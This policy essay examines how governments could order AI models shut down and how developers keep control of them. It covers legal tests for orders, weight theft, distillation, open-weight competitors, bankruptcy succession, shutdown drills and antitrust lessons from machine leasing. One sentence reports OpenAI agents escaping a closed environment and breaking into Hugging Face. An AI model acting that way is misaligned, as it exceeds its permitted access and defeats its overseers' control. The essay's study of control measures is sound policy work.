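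Source code is easier to defend as speech than weights are, because programmers write it and other programmers read it. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand or can read an argument in them. Writers elsewhere in Lawfare still contend that language models have a clear claim to count as pure speech, since they are models of human expression. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues instead that a model's answers are often not a message from any person. ChatGPT may name Paul as its favorite Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagrees. The article accepts, however, that some laws on weights or outputs could be unconstitutional.

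Even if weights are speech, the government might be able to restrict them. *The Open Weight Paradox* overstates the law when it says that courts apply their strictest test to any prior restraint on code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against publishing it, using a more lenient test because the law was aimed at what the program did. The government could use a similar argument to defend a ban on publishing weights that help people make biological weapons, but not a ban based on the opinions a model expresses.

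The objection matters most for a condition that forbids a developer from publishing its weights. An order to suspend a hosted model is less like the Bernstein case, because the developer is running a service and can still publish anything about the model. But if officials used such orders to punish a model's political answers, the developer would have a strong complaint.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) concludes that a licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor who wants to ban a film must go to court and prove the case, any ban before the court rules must be brief, and the court must decide promptly. These rules suit shutdown orders well, whether or not the Constitution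 requires them.

### What a valid order needs

Both sides of the June dispute accept that the government should sometimes be able to stop a model. Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a power to block models that outside assessors find too dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress supports a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Setting the limits of such a power is harder. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would stop and when it would be justified.

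The first requirement is a stated standard, because without one neither the developer nor a court can tell whether an order is justified. Hoefer describes two possible standards. Under an incremental-risk standard, the government acts only if a model adds materially to what an adversary could already do. Under a capability standard, it acts if the model has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. The government probably would not have acted against Fable 5 under the incremental-risk standard. The capability standard is easier to apply and doesn't make officials wait for proof while an ability spreads, but nearly every advanced model has some ability that could justify an order.

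A regulator could act for a few days on reasonable suspicion, then have to show that the restriction reduces harm in order to continue it. Anthropic's proposed scale for bypasses, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, could help with the second step. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily people can find it. However, developers should not set the passing score for their own products.

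The regulator must also put its evidence in writing. On 12 June officials gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, so the company had to infer which report had prompted the order. Evidence must sometimes stay secret, since publishing a bypass would help attackers use it, but officials can still show the evidence to a judge and to the developer's employees who have security clearance.

The order should also require the mildest step that will work in time. For a narrow bypass, this might be a stricter filter on cybersecurity questions, while the model otherwise keeps running. Sacks says the government first asked for a fix and Anthropic refused. If true, that would make the order easier to defend. A dated written request would have settled whether that happened.

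If a shutdown order has no time limit, the developer has to negotiate to get it lifted, and the government can ask for concessions unrelated to the original fault. Some of Anthropic's June commitments, such as giving officials early access to future models, went well beyond repairing one filter. These commitments may be sensible, but a company can hardly refuse them while its main product is offline.

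Finally, a court should be able to overturn the order quickly. Getting a judge's permission beforehand would take too long in an emergency, so the developer should obey the order and then challenge it. The AI Kill Switch Act would also allow a court challenge, though its orders would have no expiry date.

These requirements can define the "valid order" that the sample clause for an AI approval left open. The time limits are again only illustrations.

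> (1) An order is valid if the head of the Regulator signs it and has reasonable grounds to believe that the Model is causing, or will soon cause, serious harm that the order would materially reduce. (2) The order must describe the harm, summarise the evidence and state what the Developer must show for the order to end. The Regulator may withhold secret evidence from the public, but not from the court or from Developer staff with security clearance. (3) The order must require the mildest measure that is likely to work in time. (4) The Developer must obey the order while challenging it. The order expires after seven days unless a court hears both sides and finds that the evidence justifies an extension of up to 30 days.

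Under the "materially reduce" test, the regulator must consider whether people could use other models instead. An order should fail if other models allow the same misuse just as easily, because it would reduce little harm. The regulator can usually meet the test when the problem is a malfunction, since substitutes hardly matter in that case.

Under this clause, Lutnick could probably have restricted Fable 5 on 12 June, because Amazon's report gave him reasonable grounds to look further. By 19 June he would have had to persuade a judge that the restriction was preventing serious harm, despite Anthropic's evidence that other models could do the same things as Fable 5. If he had failed, the restriction would have ended 11 days earlier than it did.

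The clause has weaknesses. Judges often defer to the government on national security, so the hearing might give the developer less protection than it seems to. A week offline is also expensive if the regulator turns out to be wrong. And a regulator could issue a new order each time the last one expired, unless the law required further evidence.

The clause also leaves open who the regulator should be. A cabinet secretary can act within hours but is a political appointee who has other business with the same companies. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace the executive order's voluntary access with a mandatory review by the National Security Agency, backed by penalties. That agency knows a great deal about cyberattacks, but it works in secret and has its own uses for software flaws. It would be safer for a technical body such as CAISI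 to make a written finding and for a separate official to decide whether to act on it. In June the department had both CAISI and an official who could make that decision, but it has never published a CAISI finding that supported the order.

### The order and the Senate draft compared

Senators were negotiating a broader law in September. John Thune, the majority leader, led the talks with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would have required developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would have let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. The negotiators had published no text, so the comparison below rests on what Senate aides and others told Reuters.

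| Safeguard | Order of 12 June | Senate draft in September |
|---|---|---|
| Stated standard | An "unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence, with no technical test | "Unsafe" advanced models, with the details unknown |
| Evidence | Verbal, according to Anthropic | Unsettled; negotiators disagreed over who would run the tests |
| Proportionate steps | Aimed at foreigners, but stopped all use in practice | A power to block release; any milder steps unknown |
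| Time limit | None | Unknown |
| Court review | No special procedure; one customer sued | The company could challenge a decision in federal court |

The June order fails on the standard, the evidence and the time limit. Whether it was proportionate depends on whether Anthropic refused to fix the bypass and whether Lutnick knew the company couldn't sort its users by nationality. Officials who understood how the service worked would have known they were in effect ordering a worldwide shutdown.

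The Senate draft is clearly better on court review, which would be provided by statute instead of depending on a customer's lawsuit. But a right to sue is much less useful without a clear standard, because a judge with only the word "unsafe" to apply will tend to accept the government's opinion. The draft also concerned the release of models, and it is unclear whether it would have covered a model already in use. Fable 5 had been public for three days when Lutnick acted, so a power that ended at release would not have applied to it.

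The talks had stalled by 29 September, when *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

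## Testing whether control holds in practice

A regulator may have the legal power to order a shutdown, but the order works only if the developer can carry it out. Thieves, rivals, foreign governments or the developer's own creditors can take that ability away, sometimes without the developer noticing. The conditions for permission to deploy therefore have to specify how to detect each kind of loss and what happens next, and the regulator has to test the controls before an emergency.

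### Stolen weights

If someone steals the model, the developer can still shut down its own copies, but that cuts off its customers and leaves the thief with a working model. The condition helps mainly by requiring a minimum level of security before any theft happens.

The American research institute RAND published a five-level scale for this in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the attacker a developer should be able to keep out.

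| RAND level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable intelligence agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably take government help. In May 2025 Anthropic, a leading developer, introduced protections meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not a government that specifically targeted the company. That goal corresponds roughly to level 3.

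A developer's own description of its security is weak evidence, because it covers only the routes to theft or escape that the developer has thought of. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had escaped from a supposedly closed environment. A regulator should have outsiders try to steal the model's weights before release. If a model would be disastrous in the hands of a foreign intelligence agency, the regulator shouldn't approve it on the assumption that its weights will stay secret.

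The clearest sign of theft is a large outgoing transfer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a thief could copy in about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second. If the developer limits outgoing data from the machines that hold the weights to 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft takes 100 days, which gives monitors much longer to notice it. The limit does not stop an employee from carrying a drive out of the building, so the developer also has to log everyone who opens the file.

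Nobody can reliably recover stolen weights. The developer can give cloud companies a digital fingerprint of the file to search for, but a thief can change the fingerprint by altering the weights slightly. Warning the people the model could harm is usually more useful. If the model is good at finding software flaws, for example, the companies that maintain the software need to know that an attacker now has the model.

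### Distillation

A rival can distil a model using only its answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew, and they called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

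China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless on 9 September. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry did not say whether the six companies had used it. It threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms.

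There is good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model.

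It is less clear how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The agencies' figures don't settle the dispute. Billions of tokens is a tiny amount compared with the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek says it used to train its V3 model, though a well-chosen answer can teach a model far more than the same amount of ordinary text. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. The evidence that distillation helped the companies is stronger than the evidence that it was the core of their work.

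For a regulator, the speed of distillation may matter more than how much it contributed to Kimi K3's capabilities. The agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5, which came out on 9 June and was offline for much of that month. Moonshot had said it would release K3's weights at the end of July, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute. If the agencies are right, Moonshot probably collected the data within about seven weeks, so a developer's defences have to work from the day of release.

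A condition can require the developer to look for signs of distillation, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and cheap subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company would generate. The six companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers, so any one provider might see only a small part. The agencies therefore want providers to compare records.

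They also recommend giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers that are less useful for training. This is risky. If the detector wrongly flagged a hospital, its doctors would get worse answers without knowing it. A plain refusal is safer, because the customer can notice it and appeal.

Once a distilled model exists, the original developer has no technical control over it, and the regulator has to treat it as a substitute for the original model. Distillation is not in itself illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict it, but a lawsuit would probably come too late.

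### An equally capable open-weight model

Withdrawing a model does little against misuse if people can download another just as good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open and closed models as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo.

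The research group Epoch AI found that open models lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open model as caught up unless the closed model was significantly better. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

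The lag may be quite different for different abilities, so a regulator needs the figure for the ability that worries it. On hacking tasks, AISI found that the leading open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's newest estimate for hacking, published on 16 October, is slightly longer, at six to seven months. Barry reaches it in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* by comparing past closed models with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the leading open model on Epoch AI's cyber index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly.

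The true lag may be longer than these figures. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and that closed labs don't always release their best models. When models are improving quickly, even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for hacking at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

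Even a few months of restricted access can be useful. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's open model could also build complete attacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI also met little resistance from the safeguards of the earlier open models it tested.

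Withdrawing a hosted model prevents less harm once an equally capable open model is available. Suppose criminals do $10 million of harm a month with a hosted model that its developer would otherwise retire after 24 months, and an equally capable open model appears after six months. Withdrawing the hosted model after that would prevent only $2 million of harm a month, because 80% of the harm would continue through the open model. The criminals responsible for the rest would lack the skill or hardware to switch.

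If the developer discovers the hazard after nine months and withdraws its model immediately, the withdrawal prevents only $30 million of the remaining $150 million of harm. This makes f equal to 0.8 in the formula for the condition's benefit. The dates in the table are different, and the figures are again invented.

| Hazard found after | Open model appears after | Harm still to come ($ million) | Harm that withdrawal prevents ($ million) | Share prevented |
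|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 6 months | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 210 | 66 | 31% |
| 1 month | 6 months | 230 | 86 | 37% |
| 9 months | 12 months | 150 | 54 | 36% |
| 9 months (a malfunction, not misuse) | 6 months | 150 | 150 | 100% |

In the second row, withdrawal prevents all the harm for three months and a fifth of it for the next 18 months. Finding the hazard earlier has a limited benefit because most of the harm would come after the open model appears. The open model makes no difference to the malfunction in the last row, where f is zero.

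A regulator can detect this loss by giving each new leading open model the test that justified the condition. Once one of them passes, restrictions aimed at that misuse may no longer be worth their drawbacks, though the developer should still be able to stop its model if it malfunctions. The remaining remedy is to protect the targets, for example by repairing software.

### Copies and users abroad

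A copy in a foreign data centre is subject to the government there, which could seize the machines or forbid local staff to obey another country's shutdown order. The condition still binds the developer at home, and the developer can refuse to renew the copy's licence. A sealed copy should stop when its licence expires, without anyone's cooperation, unless the foreign government can break the seal. The condition should therefore bar the developer from sending unsealed weights to any country where it couldn't enforce a shutdown.

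A copy that fails attestation or requests its licence from an unexpected location may have left the developer's control. A new foreign law that forbids compliance with outside orders is another warning sign, and the developer should have to report it before anyone tests it in court.

A regulator can threaten to exclude a foreign developer from the domestic market and order local cloud companies and app stores to drop its model, but determined customers will find other ways to use it. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of proxies, called "transfer stations", through which Chinese companies reach American models that are unavailable in their region. Americans could use similar proxies to reach a foreign model that their government had banned. Governments could agree to enforce each other's stop orders, but that would help only among countries that consider the same models dangerous.

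### Who inherits the duty: Character.AI

A developer's bankruptcy can separate the model from the people who know how to control it. Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and on 4 November a court in Delaware approved the rules for selling its assets, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

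Character.AI announced the results of its bankruptcy auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million. Disney will pay $20 million for other assets, including a perpetual licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, reports that a venture fund owns Smirks and Pangs, which was formed in November, and that the court will decide on the sale after a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

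The dispute over users' conversations in Character.AI's bankruptcy sale suggests how a continuing-control condition might fare, although none applied to the company. The US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, joined 39 states and Washington, D.C., in asking for an independent privacy ombudsman. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The states also wanted nine conditions on the use of the data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the draft contract, which offered the assets "as is".

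The later agreement with Smirks and Pangs did contain privacy promises, but Rijo (2026) points out in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that they end when the sale closes. The judge could still write lasting duties into the sale order. But a regulator that waits for the bankruptcy to raise its safety concerns will be competing with creditors, who lose money if new duties lower the models' sale price.

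If a licence like Disney's covered a model's weights, two companies would hold copies after the sale, and the successor that bought the platform could stop only its own copy.

US bankruptcy courts can sell assets free of many earlier claims, so the developer's promises may not bind the buyer. A safer rule is that the approval doesn't transfer with the weights, so a buyer could own them but couldn't offer the model to anyone until the regulator had approved the buyer too.

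The approval also shouldn't end automatically when the developer files for bankruptcy. In *FCC v. NextWave* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a regulator could not cancel a bankrupt company's radio licences over missed payments for them. A regulator has a much stronger case for ending the approval on the ground that the developer can no longer stop copies of its AI system.

### Money set aside in advance

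Nuclear regulators have dealt with a harder version of this problem, because a reactor remains dangerous after its owner runs out of money. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the owner of a power reactor to show that it will have enough money to dismantle the plant safely, which is called decommissioning. A formula sets the minimum amount based on the reactor's type and size. The owner can pay in advance, build up a fund over time or obtain a guarantee. It must keep any fund in an account it doesn't control.

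The owner reports on the money at least every two years. It must also notify the commission immediately of a bankruptcy petition and get consent before transferring its licence. The estimate is the weak point, because the formula can produce a figure well below what a particular site will cost.

An AI developer's reserve can be much smaller, because nobody has to dismantle anything and a hosted model stops when nobody pays for the computers. But someone still has to guard or destroy the weights and keep the licence server running while customers move to other systems. Suppose this takes 12 staff at $25,000 a month each, $200,000 a month for servers and $100,000 a month for an auditor. Six months would cost $3.6 million, or $4.5 million with a 25% margin.

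If hospitals also need the model during those months, and running it costs $5 million a month, the reserve rises to $42 million, more than the winning bid for Character.AI's platform. Customers with a tested fallback therefore save the developer a lot of money. A young company that needs the larger reserve could build it up as its sales grow, as reactor owners do.

The following terms add to the succession paragraph of the earlier sample clause. The periods are illustrations.

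> Before release, the Developer must place in a trust outside its control enough money to run the Model's controls for six months after the Developer stops trading and then destroy the weights. The Developer must recalculate this amount every year and whenever the number of registered copies doubles. The Developer and its approved successor must complete a trial handover every year. The Developer must tell the Regulator within 24 hours if it files for bankruptcy or has less than six months' cash left. Nobody who acquires the weights may run the Model or pass it on without the Regulator's approval. If no approved successor has taken over six months after the Developer stops trading, the trust must pay to stop every registered copy and destroy the weights.

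Creditors would object most to the last paragraph, because the weights may be the company's most valuable asset. That paragraph has to be in the original approval so that lenders know about it before they lend. Even then, a bankruptcy judge might hesitate to order the weights destroyed, and the regulator would have to show that the model is dangerous without a controller.

The warning about cash could also cause the failure it is meant to anticipate, if the news leaks and customers leave. The regulator should therefore keep the warning confidential.

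### An inspection routine

An inspector should first use cloud bills, reseller contracts and backup records to list the system's copies, then check that each one is in the developer's register. Starting from the register would only confirm the copies the developer already knows about.

Random sampling can reveal careless record-keeping but will probably miss a single lost copy. If 2% of a large number of copies are unregistered, a random check of 150 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one copy in 5,000 is unregistered, the chance is 3%. The inspector can sample sealed copies but should check every unsealed one, of which there should be few. An inventory will not find a stolen copy that is kept somewhere else.

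In a shutdown drill, an independent observer raises a simulated alarm at a time the staff don't expect. Timing starts at the alarm rather than at the order to halt, because people may take much longer to decide than machines take to stop, as OpenAI's delay in September 2026 showed.

Timing ends when the last test account receives its last answer. The observer needs accounts in every region and with every reseller, including some with recently cached credentials and one with an agent halfway through a task. The observer tests local copies by keeping one, having the developer revoke it, disconnecting it from the network and checking that it stops working when its licence expires.

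Most drills can use only test accounts, but those drills don't show whether the stop works under full load or whether customers' fallbacks work. Once a year, the developer should warn its customers and then briefly stop the real service. For a model that earns $500 million a year, an hour offline costs about $57,000 in revenue. Customers who can't safely lose the model for an hour should find that out during a drill, but they may keep their service running if the observer can test their fallback separately.

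In a rollback drill, the developer restores an earlier version and repeats the prompts that revealed a fault in the newer one. The developer also has to check that the old version works with the current filters, since a rollback that removed newer safeguards could replace one hazard with another.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that the developer can stop the system reliably. After ten successes in a row, the stop could still fail as often as 26% of the time, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that it works at least 90% of the time takes 29 successes in a row. The developer can automate a small technical drill and run it every week, so 29 drills would take about seven months. Drills that test the staff's judgement cost more and could take place every three months.

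To check resellers, the observer buys access as an ordinary customer, sometimes through an unofficial proxy, and sends a harmless pattern of requests that the observer and the developer have agreed to treat as an attack. The developer then has to find the account and cut it off. If it can find only the reseller, then in a real emergency it would have to choose between cutting off all the reseller's customers and waiting for the reseller to act.

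The observer should report to the regulator, and the regulator should choose the observer and pay them with money it collects from developers. Otherwise, a developer could reward a lenient observer with more work. The observer should be able to start a drill but not stop the real service, because every extra person with that power gives an attacker another target.

The table suggests when a developer should fail, and what should follow.

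| Test | The developer fails if | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Any unsealed copy, or more than 1% of the sealed copies checked, is missing from the register | No new customers until it has accounted for every copy |
| Decision to stop | Staff take more than an hour after the alarm | A repeat within two weeks, with the observer present |
| Hosted shutdown | Any test account still gets answers an hour after the order | No new customers until three drills in a row succeed |
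| Local shutdown | The observer's copy runs past the end of its licence | No new licences of that type until the developer repairs the lock |
| Rollback | It takes more than 24 hours, or the fault remains | No further updates, except urgent repairs, until a drill succeeds |
| Resellers | The developer can't cut off the test account within a day | No new customers through that reseller |

These consequences should apply from the day of the failed test, without the 30-day grace period that the AI Kill Switch Act would allow for technical defects. But the regulator shouldn't fine a developer for a fault that a drill reveals for the first time, or developers will design drills they are sure to pass. It should fine only developers that hide a failure, miss a repair deadline or can't stop the model when a real order arrives.

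## Limiting market power and dependence: lessons from leasing

Customers depend more on a developer that keeps tighter control of its model. If the developer may never hand over the weights, customers have to rent the model for as long as they use it, on terms the developer can change. Some manufacturers in other industries offered their machines only on lease until US courts and officials intervened.

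### Why the rule favours large suppliers

Much of the cost of keeping control of an AI system is about the same however many customers the developer has. Suppose monitoring staff, shutdown drills, auditors and licence servers cost $40 million a year. A developer with $4 billion in annual revenue would spend 1% of it on control, while one with $80 million would spend half.

The condition prevents the smaller developer from publishing its weights and charging for support while customers run the model. It also takes business from companies that host other developers' open-weight models, so customers have less choice of who runs the model as well as who makes it.

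A regulator can help most small developers by exempting models with few dangerous abilities. But exempting a small developer with a very capable model would be unsafe, because stolen or misused weights do the same damage whatever the developer's size.

### United Shoe Machinery

By the late 1940s, United Shoe Machinery Corporation met more than 75% of American demand for shoe machinery, and it leased its more important machines rather than selling them. The standard lease appears in *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp* (1953), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts. Much of the lease would suit a continuing-control condition. Customers could use a machine only in their own factory, and could not pass it on or alter it without consent. United's staff could enter at any time to inspect the machine, watch it run or change it. United could attach a counter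 to record the machine's use, and customers had to send in monthly records. If a customer broke the terms or became insolvent, United could end the lease and take back the machine.

These terms had benefits. United's 828 travelling repairmen kept its machines in excellent condition and brought back knowledge that helped its research. A shoemaker with little money could start a business without buying machinery, much as a small company can now use a leading AI model without buying computers. Judge Charles Wyzanski heard from almost no dissatisfied customers, though he could not tell whether the other customers were content or afraid to testify.

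But the leases also kept competitors out. They ran for ten years and required customers to use each machine to its full capacity. United enforced the capacity requirement only against customers who did the work on a competitor's machine. From 1935, a customer who returned certain machines early to install a competitor's had to pay a quarter of the remaining monthly rent, but one who replaced them with other United machines did not.

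United included repairs in the rent, so almost no large independent repair firms existed, and a competitor had to build its own repair service. Competitors also couldn't buy a used United machine to study. Outside researchers similarly can't get a copy of a hosted AI model to study.

United softened its leases with concessions that it had never promised to continue, such as waiving minimum payments for four months a year. Wyzanski found no sign that United had withdrawn them to punish anyone. He still concluded that the power to do so gave United more psychological and economic control than a seller would have. An AI developer that can change its prices, rules and models at short notice has a similar power, even if it never abuses that power.

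Leasing also had a legal advantage. In *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Company* (1918), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a patent holder loses patent control over an article by selling it, but not by genuinely leasing it. United won that case but lost another in 1953, because the courts had come to read the law against monopolies more strictly.

The *Final Decree* (1953) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts required United to offer for sale every machine it leased, on terms that did not favour leasing. New leases could last no more than five years. After one year, a customer could return a machine by paying at most three extra months' rent, plus the cost of shipping and missing parts, and United could not charge more if the customer was switching to a competitor. United also had to charge separately for repairs and license its patents at a reasonable royalty.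 The Supreme Court upheld the decree in 1954.

The decree required United to offer its machines for sale and limited the lease terms that made leaving expensive. It did not stop United from inspecting leased machines or counting their use. An AI regulator can copy the limits on lease terms, but a duty to sell would defeat the condition that the developer keep control of the system for life.

Even in the shoe machinery case, the duty to sell did not end the dispute. The government later asked Wyzanski to split United in two, while the company asked him to reduce its duties. In 1968 the Supreme Court told the lower court to consider stronger measures, and a later decree made United give up some of its machine models. A regulator should therefore not expect fair contract terms alone to end a developer's dominance.

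### IBM

The US government sued IBM in 1952 over its tabulating machines, which sorted and counted punched cards. The complaint, as summarised in the Justice Department's 1996 *United States Memorandum in Support of Judgment Termination*, alleged that IBM refused to sell the machines, charged a single price covering both rental and repair, and restricted what customers could do with them. By 1955 IBM was leasing its computers in the same way.

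IBM settled in 1956. It agreed to sell its machines on terms comparable to its leases and to supply parts and repairs at reasonable prices. It could no longer require customers to report how they used their computers, and it generally could not forbid them to experiment with or alter the machines.

These freedoms were good for competition, but most of them would break a continuing-control condition. The developer can't monitor usage without knowing what customers do, and a customer who can alter a model can remove its safeguards. A competition authority and a safety regulator could give the same developer contradictory orders. The law that creates the condition should specify whose order prevails, or the developer will be able to cite safety whenever it wants to exclude a competitor.

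According to the journalist Hesh Wiener, the settlement led to new independent companies that leased, traded and maintained IBM equipment. The closest AI equivalent is an approved company that hosts another developer's model.

Parts of the settlement lasted more than 40 years, long after IBM had stopped making tabulating machines. By the 1990s the computer industry had changed so much that the Justice Department agreed to end the remaining terms in stages. It allowed four years for one family of computers and five for another, System/390, because some System/390 customers had programs they could not yet feasibly move to other machines. Customers with the most specialised AI systems will probably also need the longest notice.

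### Nuclear fuel

The US government owned nuclear fuel for security reasons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave it title to all fissionable material, which can power a reactor or a bomb. A 1954 law let private companies build and run reactors, but the government still owned the enriched uranium and plutonium and leased fuel to the operators.

Congress allowed private ownership of nuclear fuel in August 1964, and the government phased out its fuel leases to power companies by mid-1973. Nuclear power was becoming an ordinary industry, and supporters of the change argued that licensing and inspection protected the public. An operator that bought its fuel still needed a licence to hold it and permission to pass it on.

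This is the most encouraging of the three precedents, because the government gave up ownership but kept control. This arrangement worked because enriched uranium is hard to make and possible to count, so inspectors can check an operator's stock against its records. Model weights are neither, but the computers that run the largest models are more like uranium, which is one reason for the interest in licences built into chips.

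### What leasing is worth to a monopolist

In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase argued that a monopolist selling a durable product competes with its own future sales. After selling to the customers who will pay most, it has a reason to cut the price for everyone else. Customers foresee this and wait, so the monopolist has to charge less from the start. A monopolist avoids this problem if it leases the product instead of selling it.

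Bulow (1982), in *Durable-Goods Monopolists*, made the argument precise with a two-period model, and the lecture notes *Durable Good Monopoly* set out the steps. Suppose demand for the use of a machine in each period is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of machines in use. A machine lasts both periods and costs nothing to make, and nobody discounts the future.

A monopolist that leases Q machines earns Q × (100 − Q) in each period. It earns the most by leasing 50 machines at a price of 50, which brings in 2,500 a period and 5,000 in total.

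We can find the best choice for a monopolist that sells by starting with the second period. If customers already own q₁ machines and the monopolist sells q₂ more, the price is 100 − q₁ − q₂. Its income from the new sales is highest when q₂ is (100 − q₁)/2, and the price is then also (100 − q₁)/2.

Customers in the first period expect that price. They will pay for one period's use plus what the machine will be worth in the next, which comes to 1.5 × (100 − q₁). The monopolist's total income is therefore:

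**1.5 × q₁ × (100 − q₁) + (100 − q₁)² / 4**

This is highest when q₁ is 40. The monopolist sells 40 machines at 90, then 30 more at 30, and earns 3,600 + 900 = 4,500. (The lecture notes misprint the final formula for profit, but their earlier steps give this result.)

| | Leasing | Selling |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in use, first period | 50 | 40 |
| Machines in use, second period | 50 | 70 |
| Price | 50 each period | 90, then 30 |
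| Monopolist's income | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Buyers' surplus | 2,500 | 3,250 |
| Total benefit | 7,500 | 7,750 |

Buyers' surplus is the value customers get from using the machines, minus what they pay. A rule that forces the monopolist to lease reduces this surplus by 750. The monopolist gains 500 of that, and the other 250 goes to no one. A regulator adding up the costs of a continuing-control condition should count the 250 as lost activity. It may also care about the 500, but that money is a transfer from customers to the monopolist.

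The monopolist could also earn 5,000 by selling 50 machines at 100 and never cutting the price. But customers wouldn't believe a promise to keep the price at 100, because after the first sales the monopolist could earn another 625 by selling 25 more machines at 25. A law against selling makes the promise credible. A dominant developer may therefore welcome a similar rule, because it would have trouble binding itself without one.

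### Where the model fails for AI

AI models become outdated much faster than shoe machinery. If a model became worthless after one period, copies sold in the first period would not compete with later copies. The developer would earn 5,000 whether it leased or sold, and the condition would cost customers nothing. The faster models improve, the closer the market comes to this case. But a hospital that has spent a year testing one model may value it long after better ones appear.

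Free copying has the opposite effect. If customers could copy a model's weights and pass them on, the model's price would fall almost to zero. With the same demand, and ignoring the cost of computing power, customers would gain 10,000 over the two periods and the developer would earn almost nothing. The developer would then have little reason to train the model unless it could make money another way, so customers might not get the 10,000.

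If a rival publishes an equally good model, a developer that leases its model can charge little more than the cost of running it. The condition harms customers most if it also binds that rival, because it then removes the competition that was keeping prices down.

Bulow's model also assumes a very large number of customers. Bagnoli, Salant and Swierzbinski (1989), in *Durable-Goods Monopoly with Discrete Demand*, found that his conclusion may not hold when there are only a few. Suppose one customer values each period's use at 100 and another at 40. A monopolist that leases charges 100 and earns 200 from the first customer over two periods. One that sells can charge the first customer 200, then sell to the second for 40 in the second period, earning 240 in total. The first customer gains nothing by waiting, because the monopolist has no reason to cut the price until that customer has bought.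 A developer whose main customers are a few governments might therefore prefer to sell, in which case the condition would be a burden.

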